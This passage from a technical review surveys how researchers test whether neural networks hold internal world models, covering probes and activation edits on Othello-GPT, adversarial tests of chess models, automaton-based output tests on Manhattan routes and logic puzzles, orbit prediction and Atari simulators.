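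The removal methods may remove the property despite their low completeness. If a validation probe assigns "singular" a probability of 0.95 for every sentence, its output no longer distinguishes singular from plural, but the formula gives a completeness of only 0.1. Canby and colleagues suspect that the idea of removal is itself the problem. A sentence can have "boys" in place of "boy", but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so there are no real examples of removal on which to train a validation probe.

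*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It reports perfect completeness for its own method, although FGSM was more selective on one set of sentences. Selectivity can be scored only on properties that have labels. The BERT experiment scored it on one property, so an intervention with a perfect score could still have disturbed many others.

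### How independent the check is

An intervention independently checks whether the network uses the information a probe finds. If the network doesn't use the probe's direction, adding it should have no more effect than adding a random direction of the same size, unless doing so activates a normally dormant pathway. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the network may use a property but have spare copies of it that hide the effect of removing it.

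The check is much less independent of the labels. They determine the direction, and usually also the output that the researcher expects. Suppose the annotators call every dark patch of floor "carpet", and the vacuum cleaner's network raises the suction whenever the floor is dark. A probe trained on their labels finds a direction for darkness. Adding this direction raises the suction, as the annotators expect on carpet, and adding a random direction does nothing. The experiment correctly shows that the network uses the direction, but the researcher still mistakes it for a carpet direction. Validation probes trained on the same labels would repeat the mistake.

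To find the error, the researcher needs floors for which the names "dark" and "carpet" predict different behaviour, such as dark tiles and pale carpet. If the position along the direction is high on the tiles and low on the carpet, and the suction rises and falls with it, "dark" is the better name.

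## Board-game models and the choice of labels

Researchers need correct labels for both carpet and darkness to tell which of the two a direction represents, and on a real floor someone has to collect those labels. In a board game, a program can label the squares by replaying the moves according to the rules, then restate the labels in whatever terms a researcher wants to test. A network trained only on lists of moves is never given the board state, so if a probe recovers it, either the network or the probe must have computed it.

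*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) built on earlier work on chess, in which networks trained on game records learned to make legal moves and seemed to keep track of the pieces. That work did not examine how the networks might represent the board internally. Li and colleagues chose Othello because it has simpler rules than chess but still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

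### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must sandwich at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's. The sandwiched discs then flip to the mover's colour. A disc can flip many times, so its colour depends on the order of the moves played after it.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations at each token position. Its input is a list of moves, each written as one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for validation.

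On new games, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error at any layer was:

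| Network | Linear probe (%) | Probe with a hidden layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes did worse than their error rates suggest. Averaged over a game, slightly more than half the squares hold a disc, so a probe that could tell which squares were occupied but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong about 26% of the time. The linear probe on the untrained network had about that error rate, and training lowered it by only six percentage points. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

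*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions another explanation for the nonlinear probe's low error, which is that the probe may have computed the board itself. The untrained network only partly controls for this. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network's activations, but a trained network might store the moves more tidily, and a flexible probe might then work out the flips.

### From "black or white" to "mine or yours"

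Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reused the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games and changed only the labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for the black and white labels. A nonlinear probe using the black and white labels was right on 98.7%.

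Both sets of labels describe the same discs, in two different label frames. To see why the frame matters, let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and 0 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is to move and 0 if white is. Suppose the activations encode m and t, each along a direction of its own. A linear probe for colour can then compute a score

s = a·m + b·t + c,

and it answers "black" if s is above zero and "white" if it is below. There are four cases:

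| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc | What the score must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (t = 1) | Mine (m = 1) | Black | a + b + c > 0 |
| Black (t = 1) | Yours (m = 0) | White | b + c < 0 |
| White (t = 0) | Mine (m = 1) | White | a + c < 0 |
| White (t = 0) | Yours (m = 0) | Black | c > 0 |

Adding the two conditions for black discs gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the two for white discs gives a + b + 2c < 0. No choice of weights can satisfy both, so no linear probe can get all four cases right. A probe that uses only ownership does no better than chance if both players move equally often, because "mine" means black on half the turns and white on the other half.

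Logicians call this relation exclusive-or: a disc is white if exactly one of m and t is 1. In numbers, a disc is black when

1 − m − t + 2mt = 1.

A weighted sum can't produce the product mt, but a single hidden unit can, because max(0, m + t − 1) equals mt when m and t are each 0 or 1. This explains how the nonlinear probe succeeded with labels on which the linear probe failed.

Ownership is simpler for a network to use than colour because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my" discs and "yours", but needs separate versions for black and white when stated in terms of colour. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) make this point in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. In their own Othello network, the linear probe's best accuracy was 99.5% for ownership and 75.8% for colour. Both teams also found attention heads that draw only on every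 second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the linear result to versions of Othello with altered rules, although probes did worse on networks trained on more than one version.

Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline was right on about 35% of squares, which is worse than always answering "empty", so it is little help in judging these scores. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides a better baseline, a predictor that is given a record of which player placed each disc but does not compute flips. It was right on about 80% of squares with either colour or ownership labels. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations scored 74% for colour, below this baseline, and 99% for ownership.

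Garg gave a linear probe both the placement record and the activations. Compared with using the record alone, accuracy rose by 18 points for ownership but did not rise for colour. The gain for ownership is good evidence against the idea that the probe computes the board, because a linear probe can't compute most of the flips from the placement record, so the network must have computed them. Garg notes that a baseline with rough rules for flips would score higher, which would narrow the gap.

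### What a failed probe means

Although the colour labels were exact, the linear probe led Li and colleagues to the wrong conclusion about the form of the representation. A probe can fail because the network doesn't represent the property, or because the network represents a closely related property defined in a different frame of reference. The nonlinear probe's success suggested that the first account was incomplete, but it didn't show which labels were right.

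Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can project their preconceptions onto the network. They illustrate this with gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance between two objects. If a network that calculates gravitational forces has a neuron that represents the squared distance, a researcher looking for distance will call the representation nonlinear, while one looking for squared distance will call it linear.

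The choice of data can also hide the problem. If a researcher fitted the colour probe only on positions with black to move, the labels "black" and "mine" would agree on every disc, which is called aliasing. The linear probe would then score nearly 100%, even on held-out positions with black to move. With white to move, the same probe would get the colour of nearly every disc wrong.

However, a researcher who tests hundreds of label frames may find one that fits by chance or because it is easy to compute from the input. Nanda and colleagues' frame is more convincing because it follows from the symmetry of the rules and led to a simple prediction about how to change the network's moves.

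### Editing the board

Suppose black is to move, and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this sandwiches the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it captured something in another direction. Changing one disc in the network's representation should therefore change its predicted moves in a way that the rules specify exactly.

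Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. In each one, they picked a disc and edited the activations x until the nonlinear probe reported the other colour. Each step of the edit was

x′ = x − α · (gradient of the probe's error on the edited board).

The gradient measures how small changes in the activations affect the probe's error, and α sets the step size. They edited activations only at the position of the latest move, starting at the fourth layer. They had to repeat the edit at every later layer because those layers also draw on unedited activations. In one example, they changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, and the next layer restored the original colour.

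To score an edit, they counted the N legal moves on the edited board and compared them with the network's N most probable moves. Every wrong move adds two to the error count, because it is an illegal move on the list and it displaces a legal one. Nanda and colleagues used the same score but a much simpler edit, adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. They also tried erasing discs. The average errors per position were:

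| Edit | No edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable positions (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable positions (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.12 amounts to about six wrong moves in 100 positions. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports nearly perfect edits with linear directions.

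The baseline is the unedited network's list of moves, scored against the edited board. The usual control, a random edit of the same size, matters less here because it would almost never produce exactly the legal moves for the edited board.

The unreachable positions rule out the possibility that an edit works by pushing the activations towards those of another game in the training data, which the network then continues. That could happen on a reachable board, but no game leads to an unreachable one, so the network has to combine the altered square with the others to get the legal moves right.

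Nanda and colleagues found another direction, for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting this direction for one such disc should leave the disc with its previous owner. Doing so reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but weaker than that of the direct edits.

Whether editing a network's internal board changes its moves depends on the network and the layer. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer version of Othello-GPT that made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered most of its internal board, but editing that board did not steer its moves. In their eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no apparent effect, although the probes were about as accurate there as at any other layer. By then, the network may already have used the board to compute its moves.

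### Many local rules

An eight-layer transformer can't replay a game by updating the board after each move, because it would need a layer for every move and a game can have up to 60. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that it instead works out the present board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule might flip B4 if the latest move is A4, B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the mover's. They found a neuron in an early layer that responds to a capture and updates the board accordingly. They couldn't rule out that the network also has a single general method, but their best guess was that it has only the rules.

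Such rules don't conflict with the probe results. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Lin and colleagues' argument mostly concerns how the network updates the board. A network could compute every square by a different rule and still end up with a complete board that later layers use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model would still apply, since it doesn't specify how the network arrives at the state.

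One reader of the article also doubted that local rules are a sign of poor learning. A network would still need a separate copy of a general capture rule for every place on the board where it might apply, so storing the conditions square by square may take no more capacity. On this view, a collection of local rules could be close to the best a network of this design can do. The difference would matter in rare positions, where a general method would still work but a network missing a local rule would make an error.

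Nanda and colleagues found stronger evidence that the network sometimes finds legal moves without a complete board. They compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the top moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes got the full board right, and this happened more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required the probes to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make the current moves legal.

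The network still uses its representation of the board late in a game, although a shortcut might be enough by then because few squares are empty and a growing share of them are legal moves. Edits to that representation after the thirtieth move reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network computes its answer in several ways, or that it produces an initial prediction in the early layers and corrects it later using the board.

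Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) probed for the rules themselves in *From States to Dynamics*. They trained linear probes to recognise illegal moves and sort them into three kinds, those that play on an occupied square, those that capture nothing and those made out of turn. The probes separated all three from legal moves. However, a model can detect the first kind without representing the board. Each token stands for one square, and the four central squares have no token, so a move to an occupied square always repeats an earlier token.

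Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, using changes in how far the activations shift from one move to the next. The AUROC was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that capture nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. Using features from a sparse autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also uses sparse autoencoders to look for board features in Othello-GPT.

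### Other architectures and chess

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the findings depend on one small network. They trained seven language models of different sizes and architectures on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama-2. After training on all the random games, each model made an illegal top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the results worse.

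Yuan and Søgaard then fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's own on games outside the fitting data. On random games, the average cosine similarity was between 0.73 and 0.97, where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. They consider this much stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes.

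That claim is hard to accept because the comparison is only between models and uses no board labels. Two models could have similar activations because both keep a record of the same moves. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training made illegal predictions between 27% and 38% of the time. If networks that make illegal predictions so often still have similar activations, the similarity can't be good evidence that they represent the board correctly.

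Yuan and Søgaard also show examples in which the square whose internal vector is most similar to that of a predicted move is next to it. This suggests that the models learned something about the board's layout, but the similarity could also arise because neighbouring squares often follow each other in play. Karkada and colleagues showed that patterns of this kind can produce a map from word counts alone. Yuan and Søgaard's study extends the result about legal moves to several architectures, but the case that the network represents the board still depends on the probes and edits.

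Karvonen (2024) applied the method to language models trained on chess games. Linear probes can read the board from these models too, and Cao and colleagues cite this work alongside the Othello results. Chess is a harder test because it has six types of piece, each with its own way of moving. Karvonen also probed for the players' skill, which, unlike the positions of the pieces, is not determined by the rules.

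Skill labels are therefore less certain than board labels. The usual measure is a rating, which estimates skill from past results, and a strong player may play a particular game badly. A high score for skill also has a simpler explanation than a high score for the board. Weak players make recognisable mistakes, so a probe might detect blunders in the moves without the network representing anything like a rating. As with the board, comparing the probe with a predictor that receives only the moves would help to separate these explanations.

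### What exact labels settle

With exact labels, the researcher can treat a probe's errors as real errors and doesn't have to ask whether the probe has copied an annotator's mistakes. The rules also give the correct moves for any arrangement of discs, including arrangements that never occur, so the editing experiments can have precise targets. Switching from "black" to "mine" as a label takes almost no work, since the same program can produce either.

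Even here, the labelling rule needs care. Nanda and colleagues describe black's discs as "mine" at odd-numbered steps and white's at even-numbered ones. But a player who has no legal move must pass, and the list of moves doesn't mark passes. After a pass, the odd-even rule, taken literally, would give every disc the wrong owner until the next pass. Garg found that Othello-GPT's top prediction was legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall, so the network seems to handle most passes.

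Othello is also unusually well suited to finding a world model. Its state is 64 squares with three possible values each, and the legal moves depend only on that state and whose turn it is. Training a network to predict legal moves on millions of random games therefore strongly favours tracking the board. In most text, by contrast, such as news reports, the next word may depend on some facts about the world but rarely on all of them, and a rough guess is often good enough.

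The results weaken even within Othello when the training data changes. The nonlinear probe's lowest error was 1.7% for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games. The championship collection was smaller and less varied, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that networks that play legally nearly all the time don't generalise according to the board state when researchers train them on new tasks.

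Li and colleagues suggest that language models whose training data includes game records would be a useful next step, because the board would still be known exactly. Outside games, researchers have no short list of ways to label the data. If a linear probe for deception fails, a researcher can't tell from the failure whether the model lacks the concept or divides up the cases differently from the labels. The effects of edits are also harder to check precisely. If someone changes a language model's activations so that a probe places Paris in Italy, no rulebook lists the sentences the model should then write.

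## Testing an implicit world model by its outputs

Probes and edits require access to a network's activations. Researchers can also test for a world model using only the network's predictions, by checking whether they are consistent with one underlying state. For example, two games of Othello can reach the same board by different moves. A network that relies on the board should allow the same moves after both games, and should continue to do so if the same further moves are added to each.

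The simplest output test counts how often a network's top prediction is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented game to show that a high score on this test can be weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares tall, a program that picks columns at random moves legally in more than 99% of positions.

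### States and their continuations

Vafa and colleagues assume that the environment is a deterministic finite automaton. This is a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for which actions are legal in each state and where each action leads. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's battery holds enough charge for two cleans and starts full. The automaton has three states:

| Charge | Clean (C) | Dock (D) |
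|---|---|---|
| Full | Leads to half | Stays full |
| Half | Leads to empty | Leads to full |
| Empty | Illegal | Leads to full |

According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two histories reach the same state of the smallest such automaton exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. Looking one action ahead may not be enough to tell two states apart. For example, cleaning and docking are both legal with a full or half-full battery, but cleaning twice in a row (CC) is legal only with a full one. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the shortest continuations that are legal in the first but not in the second. The boundary between full and half-full contains only CC.

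They compare the true boundary with the one implied by a model's predictions. A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every action in it a probability above some threshold, usually 1%. There are three scores:

- Compression precision uses two histories that reach the same state. A pair scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.
- Distinction recall uses two histories that reach different states. It is the share of the true boundary that the model allows after the first history but not after the second.
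- Distinction precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really is legal after the first history and illegal after the second.

If a model always allows both actions but rates docking as slightly more likely, its top prediction is always legal. Its compression precision is also perfect, because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is 0.

A second model allows two cleans in total and ignores docking. The histories C and CCDC both leave the battery half full, but the model allows another clean only after C, so this pair scores 0 for compression. The history D leaves the battery full. The model correctly allows CC after D but not after C, so its distinction recall for this pair is 1. It also allows CDC and DCC only after D, although both are legal after either history. Among continuations of up to three actions, only one of the model's three distinctions is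 correct, so its precision is 1/3.

### Street directions in Manhattan

For a larger test, Vafa and colleagues turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of compass directions on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence starts with the origin and destination. One collection used the shortest route for every ride, and another varied the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third used random walks instead of taxi routes. The researchers trained transformers on each collection and fitted linear probes to predict the current intersection from the last layer:

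| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On new journeys, the trained models produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a model can navigate this well and pass both older tests without having a coherent map.

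The compression score is very strict, however. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair of histories, and a single mismatch counted as a failure. If each continuation had 50 turns and the model made an independent error on one turn in a thousand, it would pass only 22% of the time. The random-walk model scored 100% when only the next turn counted. Its scores also depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised its compression precision to 0.79, with distinction precision at 1.00 and distinction recall at 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression precision reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11.

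The reference automaton permits any turn onto an existing street, but the two models trained on shortest routes were not trained to give even 1% probability to a turn that leads away from the destination. Their low scores may partly reflect a bias toward short routes instead of mistakes about the streets.

A detour test avoids this problem and needs no threshold, because it uses only the model's top prediction. The researchers replaced some of a model's turns with random legal ones and let it continue. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, despite its compression precision of 0.50. The distinction scores were therefore a better guide than compression precision to which models could handle detours.

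Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their program used real streets where possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk model's map contained flyovers and streets whose compass labels contradicted their direction. To check whether random mistakes could explain this, the researchers corrupted routes from the real map at the same error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors don't look like random mistakes in routes from a correct map.

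### Othello and logic puzzles

Of the two networks from the original Othello study, the one trained on random games did well on the new measures, with a compression precision of 0.98 and distinction scores of at least 0.99. The one trained on championship games did poorly, scoring 0.00 for compression precision, 0.65 for distinction precision and 0.27 for distinction recall. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the first network still completed 97% of games legally, but the second completed only 5%.

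These results agree with those from the probes and edits. Vafa and colleagues say that older tests rated the two networks similarly, though the nonlinear probe had already done much worse on the championship network. That network also learned from games between strong players, so a low probability may mean that a move is bad rather than illegal. As in the Manhattan test, the detours are the more convincing evidence.

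The third application tested language models available in 2024 on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A state is the set of arrangements still possible after the statements so far. For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" leave the same two arrangements possible, so a model should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Across eight models, compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

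Low compression scores don't necessarily mean that a model lacks a consistent representation of the seating. The researchers asked about up to five further statements and counted a single disagreement as a failure. A model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would give matching answers on 82% of statements and pass all five only 37% of the time. The test can't distinguish occasional reasoning errors from a faulty representation of the seating.

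### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, need no threshold because they ask a narrower question. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they search for one.

Their program plays white, and the model replies as black with its most probable move. Before each move, the program tries every legal option and picks the one that leads the model to give the highest probability to a single illegal reply.

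The researchers trained 24 models with GPT-2's architecture on six collections of games, three of random games and three of games played by people or chess engines. Each test began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's training data. For comparison, they tried other ways of choosing white's moves. The table gives the share of games in which each of two models broke the rules. In ordinary games, both models move legally more than 99.8% of the time. The figures in the middle column are approximate.

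| How the program chose white's moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable illegal reply | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Largest error in a board probe | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Move the model finds least likely | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Random legal move | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Move the model finds most likely | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

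None of the 24 models was sound. The model trained on human games looked fairly reliable until the test started from random positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it had learned to play sensible moves, which kept the game in familiar positions. In two of the models, the least likely moves, which correspond to one kind of detour used by Vafa and colleagues, exposed fewer errors than random moves did. A model that passes a detour test may therefore still fail a directed search for errors.

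The successes include both illegal moves and wrong predictions that the game had ended. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the search produced illegal moves in 45% of games and false endings in 50%. Both break the rules, but a false ending is weaker evidence that the model no longer tracks the pieces correctly.

Training some models to spread their probability evenly over the legal options made their test games last longer. With 10 million random games, the average test game lasted 81 moves instead of 52. But many of these models broke down suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for every position in a sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond that length.

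### Board probes and the rules

The same study tested whether the board that a linear probe reads from a chess model explains the model's moves. If it did, choosing white's moves to make the probe misread the board should also make the model play illegal moves. These moves made the probe much less accurate, but they caused fewer failures than random moves did in both models in the table. When the model trained on 10 million random games played an illegal move in this test, the probe was usually right about the board, and the move would have been legal on the board the probe read only 14% of the time.

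Balogh and Jelasity also trained some models both to predict moves and to support an accurate board probe. With 10 million random games, the joint training raised the probe's accuracy on pieces from 88% to nearly 100%. The search for illegal replies still succeeded in 98% of games, about as often as before. They conclude that the boards recovered by probes have no causal role in most of their models.

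That conclusion goes too far because Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer. In one Othello network, edits to the board representation worked in the middle layers but not in the last two. A chess model might likewise use its board representation earlier and only carry a copy to the end. Balogh and Jelasity did not test this directly, since they did not edit the representation at any layer. Their results show that an almost perfect board probe does not guarantee that a model follows the rules.

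### Which histories a model treats alike

A further output test, from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, is to train the model on small new tasks and see how it generalises. The paper calls this an inductive-bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. An inductive bias is a tendency to extend a few examples in one way instead of another. For an environment with a finite number of states, the test works as follows:

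1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the model further on 100 labelled histories.
3. Record the labels it predicts for new histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Suppose in one round "half full" gets the label 0, and the training examples include C but not CCDC. A model that sorts histories by battery charge should also give CCDC a 0. One score measures how consistently the model gives the same label to histories in the same state, and the other measures how well it separates histories in different states. Each score is 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative model.

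In Othello, a transformer trained to predict legal moves scored 0.70 for the first and 0.62 for the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had improved neither score. One reason seems to be that the trained network grouped boards by their legal moves. Its separation score was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Four other architectures showed the same pattern. A test of next moves can't detect this grouping, because the grouped boards have the same correct answers.

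Random labels for whole boards are an odd task, though, because a network that represents the 64 squares separately might give similar boards similar labels, which would lower its separation score. The paper also reports tasks on which learning to play helped a great deal. When the researchers trained the transformers to report which colour had more discs, the one that had learned Othello was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the one that hadn't. The network that had learned Othello evidently had useful information about the board, even if it didn't extend arbitrary labels board by board.

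### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The paper's main experiment applies the idea to planets. The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. On new systems its R² was above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the force between a planet and its sun is

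F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry without knowing this law. The experiment asks whether the transformer had gone beyond that kind of prediction.

The researchers first trained the transformer further to predict the forces on the planets of our own solar system, with the correct force given at 1% of the points. Its predictions elsewhere on the same orbits were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of values. Five samples of its predictions produced five different formulas, including:

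- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first two don't depend on distance. For comparison, a simple predictor received the true state and relied on the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, but the failure seems genuine. In these simulations a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so a model that sees only positions can't work the mass out, whereas the simple predictor received it. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the training data, from which a model that used the inverse-square law could calculate the rest. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces, which removes the effect of its mass. They also trained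 a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ).

The formulas themselves deserve less weight because symbolic regression will return some formula even for noisy predictions, and a different sample of noise will give a different one. The results are good evidence that the transformer's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the model behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample.

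### Whether behaviour can decide the matter

Li and colleagues reject the assumption that perfect performance requires a world model, and say this distinguishes their approach from that of Vafa and colleagues.

Their lookup table for noughts and crosses could be adapted to the battery by listing the legal actions after every history of up to ten actions. Within that length, the table would get perfect scores for compression and distinction. But it has no entry for "half full". It stores C and CCDC separately, and their only connection is that their lists match. Li and colleagues argue that debates about world models are really about how a system works, and often about whether its good performance will carry over to new situations. This table would not cover a history of eleven actions.

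A defender of output tests can reply by citing the Myhill-Nerode theorem. On this view, a state is a set of histories with the same legal continuations, so a model that gets all the continuations right has recovered the automaton, however it works internally. No finite lookup table can get them all right for histories of unlimited length. Even the battery has more than 10²⁶ legal histories of 100 actions, so success on a random sample of long histories is strong evidence against a lookup table. It is much weaker evidence against a large collection of rules of thumb, which could work on nearly all the sampled histories and fail on rare ones.

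The inductive-bias probe also tests behaviour, but a lookup table would fail it, because adding a label to the entry for C would not change the entry for CCDC. The objection therefore applies more to tests of a fixed model's predictions than to tests of how a model learns.

A network that makes errors may still have a world model, because it can combine that model with shortcuts. A chess model could track every piece correctly in its middle layers and still play an illegal move because a shortcut had more influence on its output than the tracked board. We could only distinguish this from a model that had lost track of the pieces by examining the activations.

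Output tests also need a reference that the experimenter chooses. Vafa and colleagues' measures require a finite automaton. Balogh and Jelasity's method needs only a way to tell which moves are legal, so it also covers environments that no finite automaton describes. The inductive-bias probe requires only a rule for when two histories share a state, so it doesn't matter whether someone describes an Othello disc as "black" or "mine". But the experimenter still decides which differences count as a change of state, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* acknowledges the need to specify a world model in advance as a limitation.

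The model that allowed two cleans in total and ignored docking failed the compression test because the reference automaton tracked only the battery. Suppose the robot also has a dust bag that holds the dirt from two cleans, and nobody empties it. A third clean is then never legal, however often the robot docks, so the model's same predictions are all correct.

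## Comparing learned simulators with the environment's true state

Output tests compare a model's predictions with a reference. For a learned simulator, the reference is the environment it imitates. In most of this research, the environment is a program, so researchers can read its true state, give it the same actions as the learned simulator, and compare the results.

Most learned simulators have two parts. An encoder h turns the observations so far into an internal state z, which is a list of activations. A dynamics model f̂ takes this state and an action a, and predicts the next state:

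z = h(observations and actions so far)

ẑ′ = f̂(z, a).

The encoder can fail while the dynamics model works, or the reverse. In a rollout, the dynamics model builds on its own predictions. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the encoder would process the latest camera frame, and the dynamics model would then predict the effects of ten motor commands in a row without another frame.

### Probing two Atari simulators

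In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from a random image in several steps. The labels came from the Atari's own memory, which records the score and the positions of the ball and paddles. For 10,000 frames of Breakout, the best held-out R² at any layer was:

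| Source of the activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

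In Pong, where there are no bricks, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of at least 0.95.

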